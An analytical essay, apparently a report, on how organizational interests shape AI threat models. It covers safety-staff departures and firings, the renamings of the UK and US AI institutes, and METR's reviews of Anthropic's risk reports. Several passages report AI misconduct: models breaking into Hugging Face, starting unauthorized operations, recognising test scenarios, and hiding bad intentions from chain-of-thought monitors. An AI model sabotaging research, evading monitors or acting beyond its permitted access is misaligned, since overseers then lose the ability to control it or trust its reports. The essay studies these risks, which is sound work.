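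Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. That is uncomfortable for an employee to say about a company preparing to sell shares, but it is also an argument for more of the research he leads. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) defends the sincerity of Hubinger, Benton's former manager, on the grounds that he began working on these problems almost a decade ago, before anyone got rich from language models.

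David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's method of releasing a product, looking for problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

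Robinson blamed the culture, even though he wrote safety reports for a living and might have been expected to ask for longer ones. This suggests that the reports he was responsible for weren't enough.

In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some believed the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Axios gave no count, so "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff. The reported split is still informative because people with the same employer and similar equity recommended opposite things.

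### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety staff around the beginning of October. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

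*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a four-page letter and separate posts in which the three gave their side. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT department hadn't acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three deny leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

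OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It may have legal reasons for saying so little, and people who do valuable safety work can also break rules about confidential information. Korbak's messages to METR would help settle his case, if METR and OpenAI both agreed to publish them. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who can't tell what the three did wrong may become more careful about talking to outside evaluators.

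The dismissals also weaken Gao's earlier account. He had written that he knew of only one person who had arguably been fired from OpenAI for acting on fears of extinction, and he called that case complicated. He thought most people with such fears left because they felt sidelined, which may still explain most departures.

The letter from the three asked OpenAI to keep its most advanced models easy to monitor and to honor its promise to place outside auditors inside the company. Balesni had worked on monitoring and Korbak on something close to outside auditing, so the requests could reflect an interest in promoting their own work. They could also reflect expertise, because the people who work on monitoring are the first to notice when it gets harder.

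Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson all said things their employers did not want to hear, which refutes the strong claim that people's positions decide their opinions. These cases better fit Allison's narrower claim that an official's job predicts their demands about budgets and equipment. Several of the safety researchers asked for more of what they or their teams provide, with Coxon the clearest exception.

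### Leaving or staying

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI, argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He had recently spoken to the UN Security Council about AI incidents, and says that Sam Altman and Amodei gave very similar speeches there. The three evidently describe the danger in much the same way but disagree about whether the companies should keep building.

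Bengio grants that staff have real reasons to stay, above all better information and more resources than outsiders. Carlsmith makes a fuller case for working at an AI company. He thinks a company at the frontier can show others how to test for danger, share evidence that outsiders will believe, and support regulation. He also thinks the world is better off with Anthropic than without it, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and that an individual can do good work even at a company that does harm overall.

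He made this case even though he put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. In his view, the only good justification for trying to build it is that someone else will build it anyway. A commenter on the forum post objected that people at many AI companies believe their own company would use power better than whoever would replace it. Some of them must be wrong, and people inside a company have no easy way to tell whether they are among them.

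Benton describes the same dilemma among his former colleagues, who fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. Departures could also make a company's researchers seem less worried to outsiders. Suppose 100 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent on average, and the 30 most worried, who average 40 percent, follow Bengio's advice and leave. The remaining 70 would average about 11 percent. Outsiders who saw a survey of the staff might then think the danger had nearly halved, although no researcher had changed their estimate.

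### What critics and funders gain

Bengio also used his appeal to recruit for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that won't scheme against people. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero has no shareholders, as he says, but it needs governments to keep believing that loss of control is a serious danger. Anthropic has far more money at stake, since its possible valuation was about 10,000 times as large as that commitment. But if the danger turned out to be small, Anthropic could still sell a useful product, while LawZero would lose its purpose.

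Bengio's history shows that people can reason badly about AI even without a company salary. For years he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe", because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT changed his mind. His new view made his earlier career look worse, which suggests he is sincere, though it has also led to him running a new institution.

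Evaluators gain when governments require evaluation. Benton left Anthropic for METR and now calls for more disclosure, stricter incident reporting and independent assessments like those METR provides. He probably didn't move for the money, since METR is a nonprofit and can't offer him shares in a company worth a trillion dollars. He seems to have taken the job because he already believed that outside checks matter, but he will now have professional reasons to keep believing it.

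Academics who study bias also gain grants and standing when lawmakers prioritize discrimination over extinction risk. Strauss and colleagues found that universities pay more attention to bias than companies do. An advocacy group that raises money to prevent one particular catastrophe would likewise find it hard to tell its donors that the danger had passed.

Funders influence which dangers other people study, though they don't profit from the ones they choose. Open Philanthropy set up a team to examine the beliefs behind its grants, and Carlsmith, who later led it, recalls an early summary of its subject: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." A finding that AI was none of these would have undercut part of the funder's program. Researchers who wanted a grant also had a reason to describe their work in the funder's terms, much as Gao's colleagues at OpenAI present theirs as useful to the product.

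Critics, funders and companies also overlap more than they appear to. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic, and Carlsmith later moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic too. If all three groups name the same danger, this may be partly because they have drawn on the same circle of people.

Carlsmith's team tried to write so that a thoughtful reader who didn't trust Open Philanthropy could follow the argument and say where it went wrong. This helps outsiders check a funder's work on the questions it chooses to investigate. To see which dangers the funder neglects, they would also need to know what it declined to fund. A funder could publish the number of proposals it rejected for each type of danger without naming the applicants.

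## Do governments follow their agencies' interests or outside events?

Governments choose threat models too, and their choices can become law. An agency may emphasize the dangers that bring it funding and jurisdiction, or those its elected leaders want to hear about. An accident or a rival country's breakthrough may also alarm any competent official, whatever the agency's interests. In Posen's account of armies, officers got the policies they wanted until a foreign threat frightened politicians into intervening.

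Britain and the United States each set up an institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models, and each renamed it in 2025 after a change of government. No AI disaster forced either decision, so the renamings are a reasonable test of how much elected leaders matter.

### Britain's institute gets a new name

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas in which the new institute planned to test models: abilities that could help attackers, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control. Harm to society included biased answers, discrimination, loss of privacy and psychological effects.

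Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at a conference in Munich on February 14, 2025. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would study. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and the announcement didn't mention loss of control.

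Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That isn't quite right, because one of the four areas in the 2023 plan included bias and discrimination. But the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* shows that the summit Britain held that year concentrated on misuse and loss of control, and Kyle said other parts of his department dealt with bias. He also raised loss of control again, citing a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

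The AI Security Institute published its own list in May 2025, in *Our Research Agenda*. The table compares that list with the 2023 plan and with the June 2025 statement that renamed the American institute.

| | Britain, November 2023 | Britain, May 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed, under autonomous systems | Not listed |
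| Manipulation | Listed | Listed, under human influence | Only as foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
| Bias and discrimination | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Other crime | Mainly cybercrime | A research area of its own | Not listed |
| Use of adversaries' AI | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

The AI Security Institute continued to work on loss of control under its new name. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The institute had no evidence at the time that models tried to copy themselves unprompted. The UK government also funds outside research on loss of control through the Alignment Project, according to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In May 2026 the institute published a report on whether AI systems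 will become harder to oversee.

Several senior staff stayed as well. The AI Safety Institute had hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts, and he was still a research director in November 2026. Ian Hogarth, who was chair when Kyle changed the name, was still in his post. The technical staff had grown from 23 in an early progress report to more than 100, and the AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year.

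The minister changed the institute's name and public emphasis, but the researchers kept most of their program. This is consistent with an institute protecting its autonomy, and the partnership with the Home Office gave a second ministry a reason to defend the institute's budget. Miller found that the US Army similarly used doctrine to insulate itself from policy shifts. But the researchers would also have kept working on loss of control if they simply thought it was important.

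The reason bias disappeared from the list is less clear. According to the 2023 plan, only governments can run some national security tests, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. Universities can study bias without secret information, so dropping it may have been a sensible way to specialize. The change also had political attractions. Kyle presented the institute as a way to build public confidence in AI and so help the economy grow, and on the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services.

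The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interpreted the UK institute's partnership with a defense laboratory as a turn toward military and national security uses of AI. It warned that AI models' own cyber vulnerabilities could endanger national security. A list of threats that covers only what attackers do with AI could miss that danger, although the UK institute does study weak safeguards.

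Foreign rivalry explains less. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly AI can advance. He later promised Parliament that the institute would test models wherever they came from. DeepSeek's progress could account for that promise, but not for Britain's decisions to stop studying discrimination and to create a team for AI-generated images of child abuse.

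### The American center loses its independence

On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

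The center would also look for back doors and other hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' AI. The statement doesn't mention the possibility of an American model acting against its makers' intentions. The center's duties do include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Such regulation is a danger to American companies rather than one from AI, and fighting it is part of a commerce department's normal work.

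Observers disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a move away from reducing long-term risk and toward speed and global competitiveness.

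The center's national security testing supports the first interpretation. NIST, the standards institute that houses the center, reports that a taskforce on this testing began before the center was renamed and had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. The center's new duties toward industry support Carvao's interpretation, since Lutnick made it the companies' main contact in government. The work on weapons probably changed less than the center's relationship with the companies whose models it tests.

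By 2026 the center was too weak to impose a threat model on anyone. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His successor resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In August members of Congress asked why the center had stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. If it had been choosing dangers to increase its budget and standing, it had little success.

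The White House then took closer control of the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move from the center to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

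This looks like an ordinary fight over territory, which the theory of bureaucratic politics explains well. But the two sides fought over who would control the testers, and neither is on record as disagreeing about which dangers to test for. Critics fear that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think a tester close to the president could get more attention and money. If the center resumes publishing and some of its findings embarrass American companies, the critics will have less reason to worry.

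### What a president can rename

Trump has also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how senior NASA officials pushed to change the agency's communications and digital systems quickly, which worried some employees.

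The change was less thorough at NIST. Its main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the end of September 2026 but still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under the old name. A president can change an agency's vocabulary in weeks, so a new name is poor evidence of a new threat model. The agency's budget, publications and choice of tests are better evidence.

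On September 14, Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster" and rejected the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", as RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported. He compared the fear to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

Trump had an obvious interest in reassuring people about AI. ABC News reports that AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth, and that Trump has struck deals with technology companies that tie the economy more closely to their success. He may also believe his claim that the danger is a hoax, but his government kept testing advanced models while he was making it. Two weeks after his posts, he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his staff have since said that he has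 commissioned a report on AI's risks.

### Each American body names its own danger

Other parts of the US government were much more worried, though about different things. On September 8 three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

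Security agencies exist to watch foreign adversaries, so we would expect both honest and self-serving agencies to name a foreign danger. That they name one is therefore weak evidence of self-interest. Their estimate of how serious the danger is would be better evidence. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The disagreement resembles the one between the American armed services over the missile gap. Outsiders could partly settle the dispute over distillation if American companies published records of suspicious use.

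In November the Republican chairs of two House committees warned about Chinese open-weight models, which American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted because they are cheap and work well. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs wanted to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. They evidently saw the danger in a model's origin, since an American open-weight model is just as hard to withdraw.

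Their proposal would raise costs for some American businesses, which makes it slightly harder to explain by self-interest. But committee chairs don't pay those costs, and few voters will punish a politician for being tough on China. The proposal also suits the American developers who would replace the Chinese ones.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic, a US company, a supply-chain risk for keeping its limits on military use. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

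The argument has some merit, because an army that plans an operation around a model needs to know that the supplier won't change it or switch it off halfway through. But any company that sells a closed model can change it, including one that accepts all the Pentagon's terms. If the danger is a supplier's control over the model, the Pentagon should demand the same protection from every supplier, such as a fixed copy of the model on Pentagon computers. If it designates only the company that refused its terms, the refusal explains the decision better than the danger does.

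A federal court in California had reached roughly that conclusion in August about a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. The judges were deciding whether the government had acted lawfully, so neither ruling shows how dangerous Anthropic's limits were.

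The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best American example of organizational interest. Halperin thought that armed services value autonomy above almost everything else, and the Pentagon treated a limit on its autonomy as a threat to national security. Anthropic worried that the arrangement the Pentagon wanted would lead to unreliable weapons, while the Pentagon worried that Anthropic's preferred arrangement would leave it with an unreliable supplier.

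### Europe, China and Britain

The European Commission has no army or spy service, so the four main dangers in the EU code, which include weapons and loss of control, mostly don't follow from its existing mandate. Outside experts drafted the code, which may be why its main dangers closely resemble those on the companies' own lists. The longer list of risks that companies must consider fits the Commission's mandate better, since it includes privacy and discrimination, which EU laws already covered. The AI Office would gain work from any list, so its interest in growing can't explain why the code has this particular one.

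In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

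China is pushing hard to develop AI, so the warning could be inconvenient for its companies. But the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so limits on the most advanced models would restrict American companies first. The Party also has its own reasons to dislike anything that escapes control. An essay commits the government to very little, but China's economic planning agency made a more concrete promise that month. It said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle. Rules like those would apply to Chinese companies too.

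On November 30 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

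Britain would benefit from such an agreement because it already has one of the best-funded government testing institutes, and independent checks would give that institute more work. Burnham also risked little. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he indicated international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. If he introduces a law even though other countries refuse to sign, that will be much stronger evidence that he thinks the danger is urgent.

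Governments seem most willing to name dangers that come mainly from another country's industry. American security officials and legislators worry about Chinese copying and Chinese models. *Qiushi* has published concerns about the most advanced models, most of which are American, and in July Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. Burnham worries about AI that improves itself, which is mainly a project of American companies. Europe's rules are a partial exception because they also cover the French company Mistral, and a few governments are too small a sample to prove much.

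### Warnings that hurt the agency giving them

Statements by agencies against their own interest would help answer this question, as they did for companies, but clear examples are hard to find. Britain's institute probably came closest with its August 2026 report on unauthorized online actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The companies could have responded by giving it less access. But the report also showed why Britain needs such an institute, so it may have helped the institute overall.

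The year before, while ministers were presenting AI as a source of growth, the AI Security Institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* acknowledged that no known technical measures are reliable past AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. A problem nobody knows how to solve is also a reason to fund the people working on it.

Britain also limited the institute's role when it founded it. Under the 2023 plan, the institute wouldn't certify models as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them. An agency that only wanted a larger remit would have asked for both. But an agency that certifies a model gets blamed if the model later causes a disaster, so a smaller role may have been safer for the institute.

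A better example would be a defense ministry that published a detailed account of how its own AI had contributed to civilian deaths. The account would damage the ministry's standing and might lead to some limits on its use of the technology, with little obvious benefit to the ministry.

### Who decides, and when

Elected leaders' wishes explain which threat models a government adopts better than agency interests or outside events do, at least in the United States. Lutnick renamed the institute less than five months after Trump took office, without citing a new test result or accident. The small agency then lost its permanent director, stopped publishing and started answering to the White House. Krasner's objection to Allison, that a president chooses officials and can dismiss them, applies especially strongly here.

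Agency interest is better at explaining details that leaders leave alone or agree with. The Pentagon defended its autonomy, and the Commerce Department defended American companies abroad. In Britain, a minister changed the institute's name, but it kept working on loss of control. None of these agencies had to defy its elected leaders, so it is hard to know how far an agency could go against them.

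Outside events best explain when governments acted in 2026. The bureaucratic politics account predicted that political leaders would step in once a danger became visible, and they did. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and more incidents followed, Trump gathered the companies at the White House and Burnham decided to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. But a visible danger can apparently bring leaders in without determining what they will do, since Trump and Burnham drew nearly opposite conclusions in public. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted Trump's dismissal with the worry in Europe and China.

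Trump called the danger a hoax, unlike the British ministers in Posen's account, but he still took closer control of his testers. His policy was to keep AI growing, so his intervention brought the agency closer to the country's political aims, as Posen would have predicted, though it may not have made the country safer.

The next few months offer an unusually good comparison between two US government reports on AI. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), which would make its report due in early February 2027. In November, Clayton was also due to run the White House cyber office temporarily (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Trump's science council, which David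 Sacks co-chairs, is preparing the separate report on risks.

Both groups serve the same president and can draw on the same evidence. If Clayton's report stresses foreign spies and cyberattacks while the council's stresses the burden of regulation, their authors' positions will explain the difference well. If both repeat the claim that extreme risk is a hoax, the president's wishes will explain more. And if both warn that American companies could lose control of their own models, the evidence must have been very hard to ignore, because neither Trump nor the industry's investors would welcome that warning.

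## Company risk assessments compared with outside reviews

Comparing a company's risk assessment with that of an outsider who has studied the same evidence can help show how much the company's position affects its judgment. Such comparisons are rarely possible because most of the evidence stays inside the company. The main exception is a series of reviews by METR, a nonprofit evaluator that has read private versions of several Anthropic risk reports and published its own conclusions.

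METR has mostly criticized the evidence and reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports, not their conclusions. These criticisms matter even if the conclusions are correct, because a poorly justified conclusion gives readers good reason to doubt the company's next one.

### What Anthropic claimed and what METR concluded

The table compares the two organizations' views in four reviews. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as tampering with safety research or the training data of future models, that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

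| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | What METR could see | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, written answers and calls with staff | Agreed, and found the evidence strong enough overall |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
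| May 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low | The report and some nonpublic material | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research was low, and AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research | A private version of the report and extensive nonpublic data | Agreed that risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

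In 2025 Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disagrees mainly about hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic monitors it for signs of bad intentions. METR thought a model could learn to act on a bad motive almost by instinct, without writing about it.

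A model that is penalized during training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. METR asked Anthropic about this pressure, and Anthropic first answered that it had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer favored Anthropic, but Anthropic also supplied the correction, and METR would have had great difficulty finding the mistake by testing the model from outside.

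METR had fewer ways to catch a mistake that Anthropic didn't want to correct. It couldn't verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's written answers, to check whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, who didn't substantially contradict the company.

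METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* of March 2026 is more critical. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. Many of those tests used invented scenarios, and METR thought good behavior in them was weak evidence because models could recognize the scenarios as artificial.

METR also objected to how Anthropic described a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. But three had originally said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR didn't know enough about the follow-up to tell whether they had misread the question or felt pressure to change their answers.

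Five out of 16 is 31 percent, so the published zero depends heavily on those conversations. A bigger survey would help only up to a point, because if a single employee had got the model to do a junior researcher's job, that would matter more than how many colleagues thought it was possible.

Another mistake probably made the model look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and later told METR privately that the experiment was flawed and the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undiscovered problems.

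In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a staff survey. METR thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself.

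METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public accounts of the model automating a major field. The conclusion seems to have been right, but the report didn't give readers good grounds for accepting it.

Two of Anthropic's three factual mistakes, about training pressure and the missing answer, made its models look safer. If mistakes were equally likely to go either way, at least two of three would favor the company half the time. This split is therefore no evidence of bias, but the mistakes do indicate that a company's own checks miss things.

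METR said it would have been less confident about sabotage if Anthropic's Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence exists only after a release, so nobody can use it to decide whether to release a model. It is also weaker evidence against sabotage than against an obvious danger, since a model capable of sabotage would try to conceal it.

Anthropic's final reports also look better than the drafts METR received. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one lists 9 and 3. Anthropic's revisions to the Opus 4.6 sabotage report led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR's review of the draft is therefore a better guide to how well Anthropic judges risk without help, and it is the version METR recommends.

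### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's reading of the company's latest report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing that a gap in the software meant to block dangerous requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

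The weapons rating is the clearest case of a company's conclusion being wrong rather than just poorly supported, because Anthropic had relied on protection that was partly missing. The two METR reviews from earlier in the year covered sabotage and automated research, so they couldn't have caught the error.

Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its policy sets the threshold at double the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

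Three months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published a longer study of Anthropic's research on the same day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarized the study's central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A range that wide supports the word "plausible" but nothing stronger. The estimate is also for October, when Anthropic's research may have been moving faster than in July.

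Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that study, interpreted it more boldly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She also noted that the company's investor prospectus said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic put the crossing in the future, while an outsider thought it might already have happened. Self-interest could explain the difference, since the company was preparing to sell shares, but uncertainty could explain it just as well. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it.

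### How few cases there are

One evaluator wrote all of these reviews, and they all concern one company, which agreed to them and got the best grade in the summer's AI Safety Index. The March and May reviews cover the same model. The four verdicts aren't a random sample of company risk ratings, because a company that expects a bad verdict can refuse a review. Even if they were, four agreements out of four would be compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with companies getting the overall rating wrong about half the time.

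METR (2025) also assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and advised OpenAI on its risk assessment of an open-weight model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies could start small unauthorized operations of their own but couldn't yet do meaningful damage with them. None of these cases involves xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, which got the three lowest grades in the index.

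### What companies do with outside findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Harvard researchers looked for public evidence that companies act on what outsiders find. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published since March 2023. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as safety hazards under the companies' own frameworks.

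The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of them (86 percent), they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete fix, such as a changed model, a new safeguard or restricted access, and the company said publicly that the finding had prompted it.

A company that quietly fixed a problem would therefore count as not having responded, so 86 percent is better understood as an upper limit on how often companies did nothing. Companies sometimes have a good reason not to describe a fix, because the details can help attackers get around it. But announcing a fix also makes a company look responsible, so it is unlikely that companies made unannounced fixes in all 154 cases where they said nothing.

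Governments did little better. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings and checking that fixes work.

Anthropic's responses to METR are a partial exception, although many of them changed the risk report rather than the model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, a concern METR had raised in March. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that the company concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

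### Who decides what a reviewer can publish

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's March 2026 review but didn't use it. The publication process led to only one small change, which made a passage reveal less about how the company trained the model. METR could also say publicly throughout that it was working on a review, so people would probably have noticed if none had appeared. This openness limits the harm a veto can do, but an evaluator that knows about the veto may still soften its wording without being asked.

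In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators working inside them could take trade secrets to rivals.

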